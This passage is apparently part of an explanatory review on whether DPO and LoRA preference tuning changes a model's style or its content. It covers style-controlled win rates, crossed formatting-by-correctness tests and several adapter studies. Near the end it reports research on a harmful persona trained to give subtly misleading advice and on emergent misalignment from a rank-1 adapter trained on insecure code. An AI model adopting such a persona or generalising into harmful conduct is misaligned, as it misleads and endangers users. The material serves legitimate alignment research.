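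$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + w\,(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $f_A$ and $f_B$ measure how much formatting their answers contain, and $w$ is the weight that voters give to formatting. Length and other features can have their own terms. Fitting the equation to all the votes gives each model a strength that excludes the estimated advantage from formatting. Soumik credits Dubois and colleagues with length-controlled win rates, which correct for length.

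Suppose a tuned model beats the original in 70% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 0.85 in the equation. The tuned model formats every answer and the original formats none. If the value of formatting, estimated from other votes on the leaderboard, is 0.6, the tuned model's remaining lead is 0.25 and its style-controlled win rate is 56%.

The estimate of 0.6 has to come from other comparisons. In votes between these two models, the formatting always appears with the tuned model, so the votes can't separate the effect of formatting from the effect of the model's other differences. Preference pairs likewise can't separate style from content when the two always agree.

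The correction can also be too large or too small. If models that reason well also tend to use headings, the formatting term will absorb some of the advantage that comes from their reasoning. If a model has learned a confident tone and the equation includes only headings and word count, the effect of tone will remain in its score. Even a perfect correction would show only which answers voters prefer at equal formatting and length, so someone would still have to check whether the answers are correct.

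### Crossing style with content

A more direct test varies formatting and correctness separately. For each new question, a team prepares four answers of similar length: formatted and correct, formatted and incorrect, plain and correct, and plain and incorrect. It then computes the implicit reward of each answer under the DPO-trained model. The averages below are invented.

| | Right | Wrong | Value of being right |
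|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Plain | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Value of formatting** | **1.7** | **1.3** | |

The style effect averages 1.5 (from 1.7 and 1.3), and the content effect averages 0.4 (from 0.6 and 0.2). A formatted wrong answer therefore scores 1.1 points higher than a plain right one, so under the Bradley-Terry model it would be preferred about 75% of the time.

The averages also hide the fact that correctness has three times as much effect in formatted answers as in plain ones. This model's preference for correct physics therefore depends partly on the layout it saw in training. The effect of correctness could also come from a few familiar subjects, so a team should report it separately for ice, other physics topics and subjects that never appeared in the training pairs.

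A content effect of 0.4 is still a substantial change. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, it means training has multiplied the odds of a right answer against a wrong one by $e^4$, or about 55, compared with the reference model.

#### Scoring what the model writes

The model may still write wrong answers after training. Suppose the reference model gave a particular wrong explanation 1,000 times the probability of the right one. If training multiplies the odds in favor of the right explanation by 55, the wrong one is still about 18 times as probable. The implicit reward ranks the right answer higher because it measures only the change from the reference model, but the text the model writes depends on the full probabilities.

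A content effect of zero means only that the adapter added nothing to the model's preference for correct explanations. If the original model already explained the physics correctly, this is not a failure.

The test therefore needs a second part, in which the model writes its own answers to the same questions. The team removes the formatting from each answer and checks its claims against a prepared answer key. Separately, the team counts the headings, lists and words in the original text. This way, no judge has to decide which answer is better overall.

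#### Models to compare

The team can't tell from one tuned model's score what caused the change. They also need to score four comparison models on the same questions.

| Comparison model | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| The untuned model | The total effect of training |
| The same adapter after SFT on the chosen answers | What DPO adds to imitating those answers |
| The same adapter after DPO with shuffled labels | The effect of the labels, apart from the effect of more training on the same texts |
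| All weights after DPO, at equal distance from the reference | The effect of training only an adapter |

Shuffling the preference labels means deciding at random which answer in each pair counts as chosen. The texts stay the same, but neither layout nor correctness consistently predicts the label. If a model trained on the shuffled labels formats its answers as much as the normally trained one, the preference labels did not cause the formatting.

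A model that has moved further from its reference will often show more of every learned habit, so it helps to compare versions of the two models that have moved equally far. The team can measure the distance as the KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts. In the signature experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, changing the adapter's learning rate had a larger effect than switching from an adapter to full fine-tuning. If the team tests each method at only one learning rate, it could easily mistake a difference in distance for a difference in what the methods learn.

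### How well the implicit reward ranks new answers

The crossed test also raises the question of how far DPO's implicit reward can be trusted on unfamiliar text. It is usually compared with an explicit reward model, like the one RLHF uses, trained on the same pairs. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the two using an instruction-tuned Gemma-2B.

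In two experiments, DPO's implicit reward ranked new pairs less accurately than the explicit reward model. In the first, the models trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts came from the same dataset as in training, but different language models had written the answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also reports that implicit rewards generalise less well, and investigates how each model's method of computing its reward contributes to the gap.

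The formulas suggest one possible reason. An explicit reward model typically reads the whole answer and computes a score from its last hidden state $h$. The implicit reward adds up a separate term for each token $y_t$:

$$r_{\text{explicit}} = u \cdot h(x,y), \qquad s_\theta = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $u$ is a trained vector and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before $y_t$. Suppose the chosen answers say that ice is "less dense" than water, and a new answer says it has "a lower density". The two phrases probably lead to similar hidden states, so an explicit reward model would score them similarly. But the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the specific words, and training on "dense" may not raise the probability of "density" by the same amount.

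If this explanation is right, DPO's implicit reward depends more on wording than an explicit reward model does. A team could check this by adding paraphrases of the right answers to the crossed test. If the content effect disappears for the paraphrases, the model has learned to favour certain phrases rather than the claim they express.

The two papers compare kinds of reward model; they don't compare adapters with full fine-tuning. A weakness in the implicit reward would affect DPO regardless of how many parameters it trains. Lower accuracy on news summaries doesn't mean the model learned only style from Reddit, since what makes a summary good may differ between the two sources.

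### Adapters on new prompts

Nobody appears to have published results from the full crossed test on an adapter. In several experiments, researchers have trained adapters on preference pairs and then tested them on prompts that differ from the training data, though how much they differ varies.

#### Choosing one item from a list

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used DPO to train 50 rank-16 adapters on Qwen3-8B. Each adapter learned to pick one item, such as a bolt cutter, from a list of four or five. On 160 prompts with new alternatives, the models picked the preferred item 88% of the time on average, up from 27% before training.

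The change in the model's choices holds for new lists, but the preferred item, "bolt cutter", was the same as in training. An adapter could pass the test by making "bolt cutter" more probable whenever it appears on a list. A harder test would train a model to prefer tools to animals, then have it choose between tools and animals that were not in the training data.

The training also had a side effect on an unrelated task. Jiang and colleagues had earlier identified a "value axis", a direction in the model's hidden states that tracks whether its current approach seems to be working. They found it using simulated games in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule. The axis is the average change in hidden states from before to after the words that satisfy the rule. Adding it to Qwen3-8B's hidden states made the model more confident in its maths answers and less likely to correct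 itself. The model also wrote fewer comments in its code.

After DPO, the preferred word had the highest value of all the options in 36% of trials, compared with 21% before. The researchers then asked 20 of the tuned models to solve 225 programming problems, using the preferred word in the names of functions and variables. The models wrote fewer comments, fewer type hints and less code than before training. These measures barely changed when the names used other words, and models trained to avoid a word showed the opposite effect.

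A preference for an item on a list can therefore affect how much a model explains its code. Deleting comments doesn't change what a program does, so much of this effect counts as style under the rewriting test. A rise in confidence could have more serious consequences if it made the model check its work less, but the programming test measured only how much code and explanation the model wrote, not whether its solutions worked.

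#### Training by type of preference

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested a wider range of preferences. They had sorted human choices into 21 categories by likely reason, such as concision, humour or accuracy. For each category, they used DPO to train a rank-128 adapter on half of the pairs and kept the other half for testing. They did this with both Qwen2 7B Instruct and Ministral 8B Instruct. A judge model then scored the new answers for three desirable and three undesirable traits per category.

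Training for concision made answers about 60% shorter. In one example from Qwen2, the shorter answer also lost content. The original model lists six approaches to making a model's weights interpretable, while the tuned model discusses only sparse models and decision trees.

Vodrahalli and colleagues report significant improvement in about 40% of the categories. However, their table of significant changes lists 14 gains and 3 losses among 42 combinations of model and category. The gains are a third of the total, and the share reaches 40% only if the losses are included. Training on the clarity pairs lowered Ministral's clarity score, and training on the instruction-following pairs lowered Qwen2's instruction-following score.

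Concision, humour and engagement improved in both models, but accuracy did not improve in either. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that LoRA is better suited to style than to accuracy, citing earlier work on teaching models facts. Their results fit this idea but do not test it, because the team did not fine-tune all of a model's weights for comparison.

The paper also mentions that some categories had few examples, but this can't explain the result for accuracy. Its percentages imply about 2,600 training pairs for accuracy and about 130 for humour, yet humour improved in both models.

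The contents of the pairs are a more likely explanation. Joking and layout are habits that carry over to new answers, while most factual corrections don't. Full fine-tuning on the same pairs would have the same problem. The "accuracy" label is also uncertain, because the prompt asked GPT-4o for the "most likely stylistic reason(s)" behind each choice. In some of the pairs, the chosen answer may only have sounded more precise.

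The position of the adapters may also have contributed. Vodrahalli and colleagues put them only on the attention matrices, where adapters gave worse results than on the feed-forward matrices in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments. To test their suggestion properly, a team would have to train adapters on all the matrices, separately train all the weights on the same pairs, and check the answers for factual errors.

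#### Training a character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to change an assistant's whole character. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately harmful one. A larger model produced the chosen answers while playing the persona, and the model being trained produced the rejected answers without being told to play it. They then trained a rank-64 adapter by DPO, with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model and a term that raised the probability of the chosen answers.

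In a second stage, the DPO-trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers used SFT to train another rank-64 adapter on these texts. They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

To test whether a persona was more than role-play, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any act and answer as themselves. A classifier then identified the persona from the answer more often for the trained models than for models given the persona only as an instruction. Adding steering vectors worked well for two models but poorly for Qwen.

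In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, the user replied "Tell me more," and the tuned model wrote the second answer. The table shows the classifier's F1 score for identifying the persona in that second answer. The score falls with both missed and mistaken identifications, and its maximum is 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
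| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO with an adapter therefore produced a persona that usually persisted after an earlier answer in a different voice, and the SFT stage made it more robust. Neither test measured whether the persona would withstand later training.

A persona can be robust and still mainly affect style. The classifier had to recognise a writing style, and Maiya and colleagues describe their method as changing "manner over content". For example, when a user asks where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all refuse to help, each in its own style.

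The harmful persona shows that the same method can change content too. Its instructions called for plausible but misleading advice, so many of the chosen answers contained subtle errors. After both stages of training, Llama's accuracy fell from 45.9% to 34.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Both tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so a change of tone in the model's own writing can't directly explain the drops.

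The harmful persona lowered Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 54.7% to 35.6% but left its accuracy on MMLU almost unchanged, at 73.5% compared with 74.1%. Qwen may have kept its knowledge and become more likely to endorse falsehoods. But the MMLU prompts included five solved examples, which may have weakened the persona, while the TruthfulQA prompts had none.

Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell by about 7 points with the loving persona and with one that puts human flourishing first. Llama's score fell by 3 points or less with the same personas, and Gemma's rose slightly. An appealing character can therefore come with a loss of accuracy, as warmth did in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, though not in every model. These scores come from the models after both stages, so they don't show how much of the change DPO caused.

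#### Emotions and other languages

A trained style may carry over to some tasks but not others. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* trained LoRA adapters to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct express particular emotions. After DPO, the intended emotion appeared in 57.8% of open-ended answers. When the model had to choose its current emotion from a list, it chose the intended one only 34.0% of the time.

The small number of trained parameters probably doesn't explain the weaker result on the list. Steering the model by adding a fixed vector at two middle layers scored 74.5% in open-ended answers and 98.6% on the list. Telling the model which emotion to express scored 100% on the list. The vector came from a different dataset than the DPO pairs, so the training data may explain much of the gap.

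*Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (Malíčková, 2026) tested a tuned model on new prompts in other languages. Malíčková trained a rank-16 adapter by SFT and then by DPO on 440 pairs that favoured short, probing questions over long, compliant replies. The tuned model's answers averaged fewer than six words in all seven languages tested. They ended with a question in 60% of the Spanish tests and 30% of the English ones, but in none of the German or Portuguese ones.

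A surface habit seems to transfer more easily than a way of dealing with the user, but the evidence is weak. Each language had only ten prompts. The model also asked no questions in Slovak, the source language of the training, so we can't learn much about transfer from their absence in other languages.

#### The labellers' opinions

A model might also learn opinions that never appear in the preference pairs it is trained on. A small, informal experiment tested this with choices made by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. For each country, the experimenters used DPO to train a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 600 pairs from neutral conversations. They then asked the models international survey questions and compared the answers with those of people in each country.

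The models showed no reliable tendency to agree with the country whose preferences they had learned. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models matched their own countries about 0.02 better than the others, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. All four confidence intervals included zero.

This is weak evidence for the surface hypothesis because the adapters had also learned very little style. Only 3 of 22 measured features of writing differed reliably between the American and British models. A classifier identified which model wrote an answer 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing "American". The training was probably too weak to show whether style or opinion transfers more easily.

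### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a rank-1 adapter can substantially change a model's conduct outside its training data, which would be unexpected if low rank restricted an adapter to style. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave harmfully in general.

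*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 on Qwen2.5 models. The training used SFT on insecure code, with no rejected answers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, broad misalignment was most common with the rank-1 adapter and fell almost to zero at rank 64, but the rate of insecure code rose unevenly with rank. Full fine-tuning produced no broad misalignment.

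According to the paper, a higher rank gives training enough freedom to learn only the narrow skill. A rank-1 adapter has less freedom, so training uses a general harmful persona that the model can already represent. Low rank alone is not enough to cause broad misalignment, since smaller models did not show the effect. They may lack a suitable direction, or training may not use it.

This is a counterexample to the idea that low-rank changes affect only style, because harmful behaviour is conduct. It is not evidence about DPO, which might use a single direction differently. The rank-1 adapter also affected the broadest range of behaviour but was the least effective at teaching the model to write insecure code, so a change can spread widely even when the model hasn't learned its task well.

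Similarly, a rank-1 adapter trained on the ice pairs might make a model more careful about facts in general, or only make it sound more careful, while teaching it little about ice. Running the crossed test at several ranks, with the same pairs and with questions on unrelated subjects, would show which happens.
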